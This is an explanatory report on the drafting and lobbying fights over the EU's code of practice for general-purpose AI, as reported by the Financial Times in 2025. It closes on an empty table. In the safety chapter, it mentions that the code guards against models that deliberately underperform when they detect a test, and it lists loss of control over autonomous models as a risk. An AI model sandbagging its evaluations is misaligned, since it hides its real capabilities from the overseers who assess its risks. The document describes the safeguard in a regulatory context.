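# Barbara Moens's Financial Times reporting on the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

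## The AI Act, the code of practice and Moens's work at the Financial Times

The AI Act is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Part of it deals with general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their own products. The Act sets out what the developers of such models must achieve but gives little detail on how. The code of practice for general-purpose AI describes one way to meet these requirements. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the code on 10 July 2025, after more than nine months of drafting during which technology companies and the US government lobbied heavily. Barbara Moens has covered technology and competition for the Financial Times (FT) in Brussels since January 2025, when the code was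 half written.

### What every provider must do

The Act places its duties on the "provider", meaning the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market. The European Commission's *Article 53*, the legal text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, contains four main duties for every provider of a general-purpose model. The company must:

- keep technical documentation up to date, covering how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and give it to the authorities on request;
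- give businesses that want to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, and to meet their own duties under the Act;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes detecting and respecting the opt-outs of rights holders who do not want others to mine their works for data;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

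The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, also organised the drafting of the code. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and architecture are exempt from the two documentation duties, but they still need a copyright policy and a training summary. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk.

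### The extra duties for systemic risk

"Systemic risk" is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces the legal definition, which covers risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Such a risk must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that use the model.

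Providers of these models must meet the obligations in Article 53 and several more. *Article 55*, as reproduced by RGPD, requires them to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it fail or misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale and use, record and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack.

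Which rules apply to a model depends first on the computing power used to train it. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Above 10^25 operations, the law presumes systemic risk, though the Commission is reviewing that threshold. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Push Back at a Crucial Time* reported that in early 2025 Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, estimated that 10 to 15 models exceeded the upper threshold. He named OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI among the companies. The heaviest duties therefore fell on a few firms, most of them American and all able to afford lobbyists in Brussels.

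### Why the law left the detail to a code

The duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risk does not specify which tests a company must run or how much it must do to comply. EU product law usually fills such gaps with harmonised standards, technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. No such standard existed for general-purpose models, and the Commission had not yet requested one, so the code served as a stopgap. The European Policy Centre's *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (2025) describes it as a tool for easing compliance while outside bodies develop the technical standards.

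The choice was also partly political. The Commission's original 2021 proposal predated ChatGPT and had no chapter on general-purpose models. When the European Parliament and the member states added rules for them, neither proposed codes of practice. The idea seems to go back to an informal paper of November 2023, in which France, Germany and Italy objected to untested rules for these models and asked for mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct. Negotiators then added codes of practice to the Act in the final, closed-door talks.

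Article 56 of the AI Act makes the AI Office responsible for encouraging and facilitating the codes, and allows it to invite all providers to adhere to them. Codes had to be ready by 2 May 2025, according to the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 56*. The same text allowed the Commission to adopt binding common rules instead if no code was final by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office found the code inadequate. A company that disliked the drafts therefore had to consider that it might have less influence over the rules that replaced them.

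The Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August, with enforcement to follow later (AP, 2025). Lawmakers had planned for three months between a finished code and binding duties, but the drafters missed the May deadline, so providers had about three weeks.

### What "voluntary" means

A provider that formally commits to the code, or to one of its chapters, becomes a signatory. The Commission promised signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that choose another route, according to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. When the AI Office examines a signatory, it concentrates on whether the company keeps its commitments. It may also count those commitments in the company's favour when it sets a fine.

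The Commission can still find that a signatory has not complied with the Act. Article 53 lets providers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance, but gives a "presumption of conformity" only to those that follow a harmonised standard. A code must be approved before providers can rely on it this way, and the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, assess whether it adequately covers the legal duties. The Commission can also give a code "general validity" across the EU, but the Act does not spell out the consequences.

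A provider that does not sign the code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" and submit them to the Commission for assessment. Article 55 contains the same requirement for models with systemic risk. The provider has to explain its own system to the AI Office and can expect more requests for information. It still has to document its models, respect copyright opt-outs and, where Article 55 applies, test for systemic risk. It also has to fill in the AI Office's template for the training summary, which is separate from the code and applies to every provider.

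The code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding. News coverage did not always distinguish the two. The line under the headline of the Financial Times' July 2025 article *EU pushes ahead with AI code of practice* called the code "delayed rules", though the article itself described it more exactly, as a document that helps explain rules due the following month.

Paul, Weiss, a US law firm, quotes the official description of the code as guidance for meeting existing obligations "without creating new ones". Companies argued in 2025 that the drafts went beyond this. In *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) attribute the heated debate to the code's importance for putting the Act into practice. That seems right. Although the code is not binding, the regulator uses it as a reference point, so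 it also matters to companies that don't sign it, since they have to show that their own methods are adequate.

### Who wrote the drafts

The AI Office opened the process on 30 July 2024 with a call for participants and a public consultation. The six-week consultation ran in midsummer, and eleven technology trade associations asked for at least two more weeks. The Commission extended the deadline to 18 September, according to the summaries in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast The EU AI Act Newsletter*. The consultation received almost 430 submissions, and nearly 1,000 people attended the first plenary, held online on 30 September. Preliminary results presented there showed that model providers disagreed with other participants about how much companies should disclose about their data and how they should assess risk.

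One of four working groups covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered how to identify and assess systemic risk, which technical measures reduce it, and how companies should govern it internally. The AI Office appointed independent experts as unpaid chairs and vice-chairs of the groups. Most came from computer science or AI governance, and only those in charge of copyright were lawyers. More than half worked at institutions outside the EU, including Stanford, Oxford, Cambridge and universities in Montréal and Ottawa.

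These experts controlled the drafting, which is unusual for an EU instrument. Unlike drafters in the standards bodies, the chairs of the code did not have to seek consensus and could keep a rule that most participants opposed. But their decisions were not final, because the code needed the AI Office's approval and companies willing to sign it. Anyone who lost an argument with the chairs therefore had good reason to take it to the Commission.

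Access to the chairs was uneven. Providers met them in dedicated workshops. Civil society groups, academics and other companies could send written comments and attend plenaries, where few of them got to speak, though the chairs were free to arrange further meetings with anyone who asked. In a letter published by the news outlet Politico in the summer of 2024, seven members of the European Parliament objected to an apparent plan to begin with model providers alone, which could have let the companies define their own practices. The AI Office did open the process to others, but it kept the separate workshops. Article 56 offers some support for them, since it invites providers to participate in drawing up codes and says that other groups may "support the process". Providers are also the only ones who can sign, and they know their models best. The lawmakers' concern still applies, however, because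 the companies that the code would restrain had the best access to the chairs.

The timetable was tight, with the Commission expecting a first draft around 3 November 2024 and a final text in April 2025. The first draft appeared on 14 November. It was 36 pages long and left many questions open. It contained a part for all providers, a classification of systemic risks, and a part on how providers of the most capable models should handle those risks.

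The second draft followed five weeks later, on 19 December, and had grown to 66 pages. The chairs had replaced the first draft's measures and sub-measures with commitments, measures and key performance indicators, and had merged the two parts on systemic risk. In a note added to the draft, the AI Office suggested that the discussion of what counts as systemic risk might belong in Commission guidelines instead. Three months into the work, the office and the chairs had not settled what the code should cover. The third draft came out in March 2025, and the final text missed the legal deadline by more than two months.

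### Moens's beat and the FT's articles

Before joining the Financial Times, Moens covered Belgian politics for the daily *De Tijd* and then became chief EU correspondent at Politico in Brussels. Talking Biz News announced that the FT had hired her to cover competition and technology from January. The Capitol Forum's speaker biography, *Barbara Moens*, says she also covers digital policy, and lists artificial intelligence and the EU's digital rulebook among her subjects. *Barbara Moens*, from the Brussels think tank CERRE, also lists competition, technology and digital policy as her fields.

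The November and December 2024 drafts of the code came out before Moens started at the FT, so she did not write the paper's coverage of them. It is unconfirmed which of its reporters did.

Her authorship of the 2025 articles is harder to establish than her job title suggests, because the FT is behind a paywall and copies published elsewhere tend to omit the reporters' names. The FT's Chinese site carries the full July article on the code's publication without a byline. The Irish Times' *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025) reprints a November FT story under the FT's copyright line, also without a byline. OODA Loop's *EU set to water down landmark AI act after Big Tech pressure* keeps that story's original headline, and Fortune (2025) was already citing the story on 7 November.

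This report relies on secondary sources for other FT articles. Cooley's *European CEOs Urge Brussels to Halt Landmark AI Act* (2025) is the law firm's notice that the FT had quoted one of its partners, and it names no reporter. Meyer's *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* (2025) credits the FT with first reporting a letter from members of the European Parliament. PYMNTS summarises an FT story about technology companies' resistance to EU rules. A news aggregator lists a longer FT feature, *How the AI Act became a case study for critics*, though the wording of the listing may be the aggregator's own.

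All six articles fall within Moens's beat, so she may well have written or co-written several of them, but none has a confirmed byline.

| Date | Headline | Byline | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed; summary in PYMNTS | Technology companies challenge EU rules, and Meta refuses to sign the code |
| By 26 March 2025 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed; credited to the FT by Meyer | Lawmakers warn against weakening the AI rules |
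| Early July 2025 | European CEOs Urge Brussels to Halt Landmark AI Act | Unconfirmed; notice from Cooley | Heads of large European companies ask for a two-year pause |
| About 10 July 2025 | EU pushes ahead with AI code of practice | Unconfirmed; unsigned on the FT's Chinese site | The Commission publishes the code |
| By 7 November 2025 | EU set to water down landmark AI act after Big Tech pressure | Unconfirmed; unsigned in The Irish Times | A draft proposal would pause parts of the Act |
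| Undated, probably November 2025 or later | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed; aggregator entry only | A feature on the Act's history and the delay to a key part of it |

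## The dispute over the third draft, February to May 2025

On 14 February 2025, while the chairs were still working on the third draft, the FT published an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy. She said Brussels had to ensure "that we are not creating more reporting obligations for our companies", according to UKTIN's *Europe relaxes AI regulation in bid to keep up*. The code would limit reporting to what the existing AI rules required. The published accounts of the interview do not name the reporter, so it is unconfirmed whether Moens conducted it.

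The interview also covered the AI Liability Directive, a 2022 proposal the Commission had just dropped, which would have made it easier for consumers to sue over harm from AI products. According to *Europe denies dropping AI liability rules under pressure from Trump*, Virkkunen denied that US pressure was the reason and said the EU wanted to become more competitive by cutting red tape. The timing looked awkward because US Vice President JD Vance had attacked European technology rules in Paris that Tuesday, and the Commission published the work programme confirming the withdrawal the next day. The programme was almost certainly written before the speech, so the speech itself probably changed nothing, though earlier pressure may have played a part. Members of the European Parliament's legal affairs committee later questioned Virkkunen at length about the withdrawal, and Agence Europe criticised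 her answers in *Henna Virkkunen evasive in response to criticism*.

Her remark about reporting mattered more for the code because US companies were complaining that the drafts demanded more than the AI Act did. As the commissioner responsible, she had now publicly accepted that the code should not go beyond the Act, at least on reporting.

### The objection that the code went beyond the Act

At a company event in Brussels on 4 February, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code introduced "even more rules that go beyond the AI Act" and that Meta would not sign the second draft, from December, as it stood (Euronews, 2025). He also said the code created "unnecessary hurdles" for Western open-source models, according to Agence Europe's *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is infeasible* (2025). Eight digital-industry lobby groups had made a similar argument to the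 Commission in early January. On 10 February, Politico published an interview in which Kent Walker, Google's most senior public affairs official, called the plan a "step in the wrong direction" (Haeck, 2025).

Google and Microsoft were more specific in confidential papers for EU governments. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, saw the papers and described them in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. Both companies objected to the copyright measures, which included "due diligence" on datasets acquired from others. They said the measures would "reverse the burden of proof" in copyright law.

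The evidence that companies also resisted external evaluation is less direct. An anonymous employee of a non-profit told the campaigners that the industry had pushed back on it, though far less than on copyright. The chairs recorded concerns from unnamed "stakeholders" that the market for external evaluators was not yet mature enough.

The objection to external testing had some basis in the wording of the law. Article 55 requires adversarial testing but does not specify who must do it. Recital 114, in the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions internal and independent external testing as alternatives. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), by contrast, generally required outside assessment. From 2 November 2025, before releasing a model, signatories were to have independent assessors examine every systemic risk they had identified.

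The draft made exceptions for models derived from one already shown to be safe and for models at least as safe as another on the market. A company that could not find a qualified assessor could still go ahead, but had to account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable. A company that wanted the benefits of signing would have had to accept a form of testing that the Act does not prescribe, though the chairs could answer that the code was only one way to comply.

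The copyright objection was weaker. Article 53 does not mention datasets acquired from others, but it requires a policy to comply with copyright law, and a company that never asks where its data came from can hardly claim to have one. The duty therefore seems to require some checking of suppliers. The second draft also required providers to accept complaints from rights holders and to reduce the risk of models reproducing protected works. Whether these measures went beyond the Act depends on how much a "policy to comply" must contain.

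The third draft, published on 11 March, partly accommodated the companies. For datasets acquired from others, signatories now had to make "reasonable efforts" to find out whether the supplier's web crawlers had followed robots.txt, the file a website uses to tell crawlers which pages to avoid. The chairs added that nobody had to check compliance for each individual work.

The chairs also dropped the key performance indicators, a fixed six-monthly re-evaluation of models and a separate assessment of whether companies were following their own safety frameworks. Providers in particular had complained about the paperwork. Signatories would have to publish their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce risk, a change the chairs made "to better align with the AI Act". They kept external assessment, with a grace period until November.

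### Four risks for everyone, the rest on conditions

The change that caused the most political trouble was in an appendix. The third draft listed four types of systemic risk that every signatory with a model in this class had to assess:

- cyber offence, meaning help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- manipulation of people's behaviour that causes significant harm on a large scale;
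- loss of control over autonomous models.

Another list, of "other types of risks for potential consideration", included discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, child sexual abuse material, the environment, financial stability and democratic processes. Signatories had to assess one of these risks only if they could reasonably foresee that their model would pose it as a systemic risk and if it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

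A company had to define measurable levels of danger for each of the four mandatory risks, including at least one level that it would treat as unacceptable. For any other risk it selected, defining these levels was optional.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) already separated five mandatory risks from a list of additional ones for companies to consider. The third draft changed the place of discrimination and, less obviously, of elections.

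| Risk | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of human oversight or control | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Mandatory | Conditional, as a risk to non-discrimination |
| Election interference | Mandatory, as an example of large-scale manipulation | Manipulation mandatory, but without any mention of elections; democratic processes conditional |
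| Privacy, child sexual abuse material | For consideration | Conditional |

The chairs explained that they had narrowed the mandatory list to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They wrote that some of the risks they left out were serious but better addressed by other parts of the AI Act and by laws such as the EU's data protection regulation and the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms.

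There is a textual argument for taking large-scale discrimination off the mandatory list, since the Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities and even a small model without them can discriminate. But the chairs had used the same criterion in December and still made the risk mandatory. They did not explain in their note on the changes why it no longer qualified. The Act's recital 110 also counts against the change, because it names harmful bias and discrimination among the risks these models can pose, as the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out.

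The draft required signatories to assess the other risks in some cases, although critics called these risks voluntary. Under its wording, for example, a signatory "shall" select a systemic risk of discrimination for assessment if the risk is foreseeable and specific to its model's capabilities. The signatory also had to document the selection in a report on the model, but it judged for itself what was foreseeable. The chairs made the requirement less clear by describing these, in a note, as risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future".

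The choice also affected outside assessments. In a joint letter published by the Center for Democracy and Technology (2025), civil society groups warned that assessors would examine only the risks a provider had identified. A company that did not identify discrimination as a risk would therefore also avoid an independent check on it.

### The lawmakers' letter

On 25 March, eight people who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Virkkunen to object. The FT reported the letter first, according to Meyer, who published the full text in Fortune. No available account names the FT reporter, as with the February interview.

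According to Computing's summary of the FT story, *MEPs warn EU against weakening landmark AI rules*, EU officials were debating whether to make more of the rules voluntary, including measures against violent and false content and against interference in democratic processes. The debate took place amid heavy lobbying by large technology companies and Donald Trump. PYMNTS's *EU Lawmakers Warn Against Weakening AI Regulations* (2025) adds that the changes could exempt companies such as OpenAI and Google from key obligations.

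The letter supports the core of this but differs in emphasis. It refers to "the current geopolitical situation" and to what might happen if the providers of powerful models adopted "more extreme political positions", but does not mention Trump, the United States or lobbying. The link to Washington came from the reporting and interviews. Brando Benifei, the first signatory, told Meyer that he thought there was US pressure, and that it would be "very naive" to expect concessions to satisfy the Trump administration.

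Five of the signatories were sitting members of the European Parliament: Benifei, Axel Voss, Svenja Hahn, Kim van Sparrentak and Sergey Lagodinsky. Computing's headline implies that all the signatories were, but Deirdre Clune and Petar Vitanov had left the Parliament, and Carme Artigas had negotiated for the member states while Spain held the Council presidency. The group included politicians from the centre-right, liberals, social democrats and Greens, so it carried some authority on what the negotiators had meant.

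They said that using a code of practice to reinterpret and narrow a law that Parliament and Council had agreed was "dangerous" and undemocratic, and created legal uncertainty. In a footnote they cited EU case law under which only the legislature may adopt a law's essential rules. They asked Virkkunen to ensure a "clear, concrete and strong" code that covered risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, and to reject any code that did not.

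The lawmakers accused the drafters of confusing the test for which models pose systemic risk, which depends partly on capabilities, with the question of which risks those models' providers must assess. But the Act's definition of systemic risk opens by referring to high-impact capabilities. The lawmakers left out that opening and quoted only the later part, on health, safety and fundamental rights. They also overstated the change when they called the assessment of these risks "entirely voluntary". Recital 110 and their own account of the negotiations gave their argument stronger support.

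The Commission told Meyer that it would answer the letter in due course and that it "reserves its position at this stage pending the final draft". Marietje Schaake, one of the chairs and a former member of the Parliament, praised the letter's treatment of the law's scope and noted its suggestions for better wording. Benifei met AI Office staff on the day the letter was sent and left hopeful that the drafters would reverse the changes. At an FT event the same day, Virkkunen said the code should "help industries, stakeholders and SMEs", Computing reported.

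### The evidence on lobbying

At the end of April, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published the study that describes the Google and Microsoft papers. They based it on lobbying documents and on interviews with people involved in the drafting, several of them anonymous. They concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages" and used them to weaken the code.

The groups' best evidence is that Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask for large-scale illegal discrimination to be moved from the mandatory risks to the optional ones, and the third draft made that change. The identical wording shows that the companies coordinated or worked from a common text. The evidence does not establish that the chairs acted because of the companies, since the chairs gave a legal reason of their own and the groups had no access to their deliberations.

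The study adds detail on the unequal access to the chairs. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the organisations reportedly invited to the provider workshops. Other participants typed questions into an online tool and voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and a participant from the rights organisation Article 19 said officials told them then that only minor changes were possible. Google, however, complained in a private meeting with the Commission in January that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers.

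The authors campaign against corporate influence, and they overstated their case on at least one point. They wrote that a ban on copyright-infringing uses of a model had become only a duty to make reasonable efforts against infringing output. The second draft had separate measures for the two, and the third draft kept both. Signatories still had to prohibit infringing uses in their terms and conditions, although the third draft now exempted models released under a free and open-source licence.

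The groups also looked at Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, the consultants that helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several model providers, and the think tank counted Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the groups that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they may be politically problematic. People who had dealt with the consultants said the firms organised meetings and summarised written comments. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that the two groups announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman in June.

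The Commission did not reply to the groups before publication. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier then denied any "structural favouring" and said all participants had engaged "through the same channels", Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) offered model providers dedicated workshops, which is hard to reconcile with his statement.

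The US government had joined the dispute by then. In a letter to the Commission, its Mission to the EU called the code excessively burdensome and pushed for a pause in implementing the AI Act, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, which relied on a Bloomberg report from late April. The Commission confirmed receiving the letter. The letter is direct evidence of official US pressure on the code, but it became public about six weeks after the third draft. If it was written in April, it cannot have caused the changes made in March.

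### The rights holders' complaint

Technology companies found the copyright measures excessive, but publishers, journalists, film producers and record companies thought they were nearly worthless. On 28 March, their organisations said, "No code would be better than the fundamentally flawed third draft" (quoted in Meyer, 2025, *Publishers, journalists, and film producers attack 'fundamentally flawed' plan*).

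One of the rights holders' main objections concerned opt-outs. The third draft required signatories' web crawlers to obey robots.txt. Signatories only had to make "best efforts" to comply with other machine-readable opt-outs, and only if the method came from a standard-setting process or was widely accepted. The rights holders were right about this difference, which matters to anyone who attaches an opt-out to an individual photograph or song.

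They also complained that companies no longer had to be transparent about how they respected opt-outs. The draft was weaker on this point, but it did require signatories to take "reasonable measures" to let rights holders obtain information about their crawlers. It only encouraged signatories to publish a summary of their copyright policy.

The Commission called the draft a compromise and said it would examine the final version before deciding whether to approve it. Some independent criticism came from the opposite direction. *A planned code of practice would reinforce the EU's artificial intelligence copyright* (2025), from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, found the third draft still "unnecessarily restrictive" on copyright. Complaints from both sides help explain why the text was hard to finish, though they do not prove that the chairs had struck the right balance.

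### The missed deadline

The Act required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025. The Commission published the third draft in March, almost a month late, and promised the final text for May. By the end of April, a Commission consultation notice gave the date as May or June, and the AI Office told participants by email only that the code would come "ahead of August 2025". Kroet reported both dates and that the Commission would not say whether it would meet the deadline.

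The code was delayed, as Marcelin and Apraxine confirm. Kroet's reports give no official reason. The closest to one is the chairs' statement, in their introduction to the third draft, that they would need "additional time for consultation and deliberation" to improve the code. They had asked for written comments by 30 March, which left them less than five weeks to settle the dispute over fundamental rights, answer the rights holders and produce a text that the companies would sign.

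## Calls for a pause and publication of the code, July 2025

### The chief executives' letter

By early July the code was two months late, and the rules for general-purpose models were due to take effect within a month. On 3 July the FT reported on an open letter in which the heads of 44 large European companies asked Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The companies included Airbus, BNP Paribas, Carrefour and Philips, according to Firstpost's *European firms in panic over EU’s AI Act* (2025), which retells the FT story at length.

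The EU AI Champions Initiative, a business coalition led by the investment firm General Catalyst, organised the letter and published it in full. The signatories wanted the pause to cover the duties for general-purpose models, due in August 2025, and those for "high-risk" AI systems, due a year later. They complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" and pointed out that the code had not yet appeared. They argued that two more years would give companies time to prepare and the Commission time to simplify the rules.

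The complaint about the code was fair, but only a few of the signatories, including Mistral and Black Forest Labs, develop general-purpose models. A retailer or an aircraft maker has more reason to worry about the high-risk rules than about the code.

Hugo Weber of Mirakl, an e-commerce software company whose head signed the letter, explained its reasons in Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025). He said Mirakl was "comfortable with 90% of the AI Act", but nobody could define the "substantial modification" that turns a company using an AI system into its legal provider. He also feared that regulators in 27 countries would read the law differently. A better code of practice would not have solved either problem. His other worry did concern general-purpose models: if US companies withheld them from Europe, European businesses would have to work with worse tools.

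The FT also quoted Patrick Van Eecke, a partner at the law firm Cooley, who called the Act "a classic example of regulitis" that ignored industry's need for legal certainty. In a separate letter that week, more than 30 AI start-up founders and investors called the Act "a rushed ticking time bomb".

Reports give different figures for how many people signed the chief executives' letter. SiliconANGLE's *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act* (2025) repeats the FT's figure of 44. AFP's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) gave 46 on the same day. Heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* also gave 46, but included "forums and associations" in its total. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* lists 50 employers, and the initiative's website now shows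 58 names.

All 50 employers also appear on the longer list, so people most likely kept signing after the FT obtained its copy. Some reporters may also have left out the associations. Dastra's figure of over 150 companies doesn't match any version of the letter. It may come from a 2023 appeal against the planned law, which more than 150 managers signed, according to heise online.

### The Commission's refusal

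Some governments wanted a delay too. Poland suggested a pause at a meeting of EU ministers on 5 June, and the Czech Republic asked for at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. Virkkunen had said she would decide by the end of August whether to postpone parts of the Act if standards and guidelines were not ready.

On 4 July the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that there was "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and "no pause", because the Commission had to enforce the deadlines that Parliament and the member states had written into law. In *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says*, Foo (2025) reported this for Reuters as a dismissal of the companies' and governments' requests.

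Regnier's refusal ruled out little beyond an immediate pause in the law. The chief executives had asked the Commission to propose a change to the law, which it has the power to do. Regnier mentioned a simplification package planned for later in the year in the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025). Another spokesperson told Euractiv that "all options remain open" for that package, which became the Digital Omnibus and delayed other parts of the Act. Regnier also said the Commission could discuss with companies when their commitments under the code would start, possibly as late as the end of the year.

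Opponents of a delay disagreed about how harmful it would be. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory accused the Commission of risking fundamental rights to benefit large technology companies. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, thought a delay acceptable but warned that the law would lose momentum if the delay was long. Caroli and Uuk (2025) answered the chief executives in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* on the day the Commission published the code.

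### The text that model providers saw first

According to Firstpost, the FT's story of 3 July also said that Brussels had met big US technology groups the day before to discuss a "softened" draft of the code. But *AI model providers invited to key meeting on EU code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025), published by the regulatory news service MLex, said the Commission had invited companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to see the final version. Sifted also described a presentation to model providers. CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice* described a two-day workshop to rally support, at which the Commission would present copyright provisions it had not disclosed before. All three earlier drafts had covered copyright, so CADE probably meant the final wording of those provisions.

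The companies had already seen a revised text in June. *AI model providers see revised EU code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on 24 June that the revision streamlined the measures on systemic risk but kept outside evaluators and broadened the risk categories to include fundamental rights and democratic processes. On these last two points the June text was stricter than "softened" suggests, and both provisions remained in the code that the Commission published after the meeting.

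Two days before the meeting, Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati objected to the companies' early access. Nemitz is a former Commission director responsible for fundamental rights, and Oueslati works on AI governance at The Future Society, a non-profit. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), they wrote that the Commission had given a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and access to the latest text, while about 1,000 other participants had neither.

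They argued that some Commission officials had made signatures from large technology companies "the currency of the Code's success", so a company could get weaker rules by threatening not to sign. The Commission did not need to give in, because it could give the code general validity across the EU without the companies' signatures, or write its own rules.

MLex's reporting supports the claim about the text. The claim about the bilateral meetings is harder to check because Nemitz and Oueslati gave no names or dates for them. Their argument about leverage is persuasive, but the Commission also had a practical reason to want signatures, because a voluntary compliance tool is of little use if the companies it was written for reject it.

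Regnier did not address the criticism directly on 4 July. He called the drafting "a very inclusive process" and said more than 1,000 stakeholders had taken part. That describes the whole process but does not explain why only the providers saw the text in June.

### The FT's article of 10 July

The Financial Times presented the Commission's publication of the code as a decision to go ahead despite "fierce lobbying from the US government and Big Tech groups". The article reported that US technology groups and European companies wanted less regulation or more time, while the European Parliament and civil society groups objected to "moves to water down the rules from previous draft versions". It quoted Virkkunen in favour of the code and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a lobby group for large technology companies, against it, but none of the critics who thought the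 code too weak.

CCIA said the code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers" and left signatories worse off than companies that did not sign. The second claim is doubtful in general, since companies that do not sign have the same legal duties. CCIA's case is stronger where the code is more specific than the Act, as it is on outside evaluation.

The article summarised the code in a few sentences, most of them accurate. It accurately described the independent risk assessments as "potential", because the requirement has exceptions. It was less precise in saying that signatories commit to testing their models for the risks in the AI Act, because only providers of models with systemic risk make that commitment. It was right that the code gives companies "some leeway" in identifying risks, but it left out the four risks that every such provider must assess.

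The article ended by reporting that officials in the Commission and in several countries were privately discussing how to streamline the Act's timetable, six days after Regnier had ruled out a pause.

### The three chapters

The European Commission published the code as three separately written chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models. The transparency chapter helps providers document their models for the AI Office and for businesses that build on them.

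Under the copyright chapter, signatories need a copyright policy that assigns responsibility within the company. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, they must collect only lawfully accessible material when crawling the web, respect robots.txt and other machine-readable opt-outs, and avoid websites flagged for copyright infringement. They also need technical safeguards against infringing output, terms of service that ban infringing uses, and a contact point for complaints from rights holders.

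The third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, require each signatory to write a "framework" that explains how it will manage these risks, and to have it in force at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market. Before release, the company then goes through four steps:

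1. It identifies the systemic risks the model poses and works out scenarios in which they could cause harm.
2. It analyses each risk, using tests of the model and outside information, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable under criteria it has set in advance, with a safety margin for errors in testing and for safeguards that users might get around.
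4. If they are not acceptable, it adds safeguards or restricts the release, and starts again from the first step.

The chapter requires testers to try to draw out as much of the model's ability as a malicious user could, and to guard against a model that deliberately underperforms when it detects a test. It suggests allowing at least 20 working days for most evaluations. The company must give the AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable by the time it releases the model, although it can submit an interim version first and the full report up to 15 working days later.

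Monitoring continues after release. The company must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, to the model's written reasoning, if any, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot hold back their findings for more than 30 working days.

If a model contributes to a serious incident, the company has two days to file a first report for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

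### What changed after the third draft

Whether the Commission published a watered-down code depends on the provision and on which draft one compares it with.

| Provision | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
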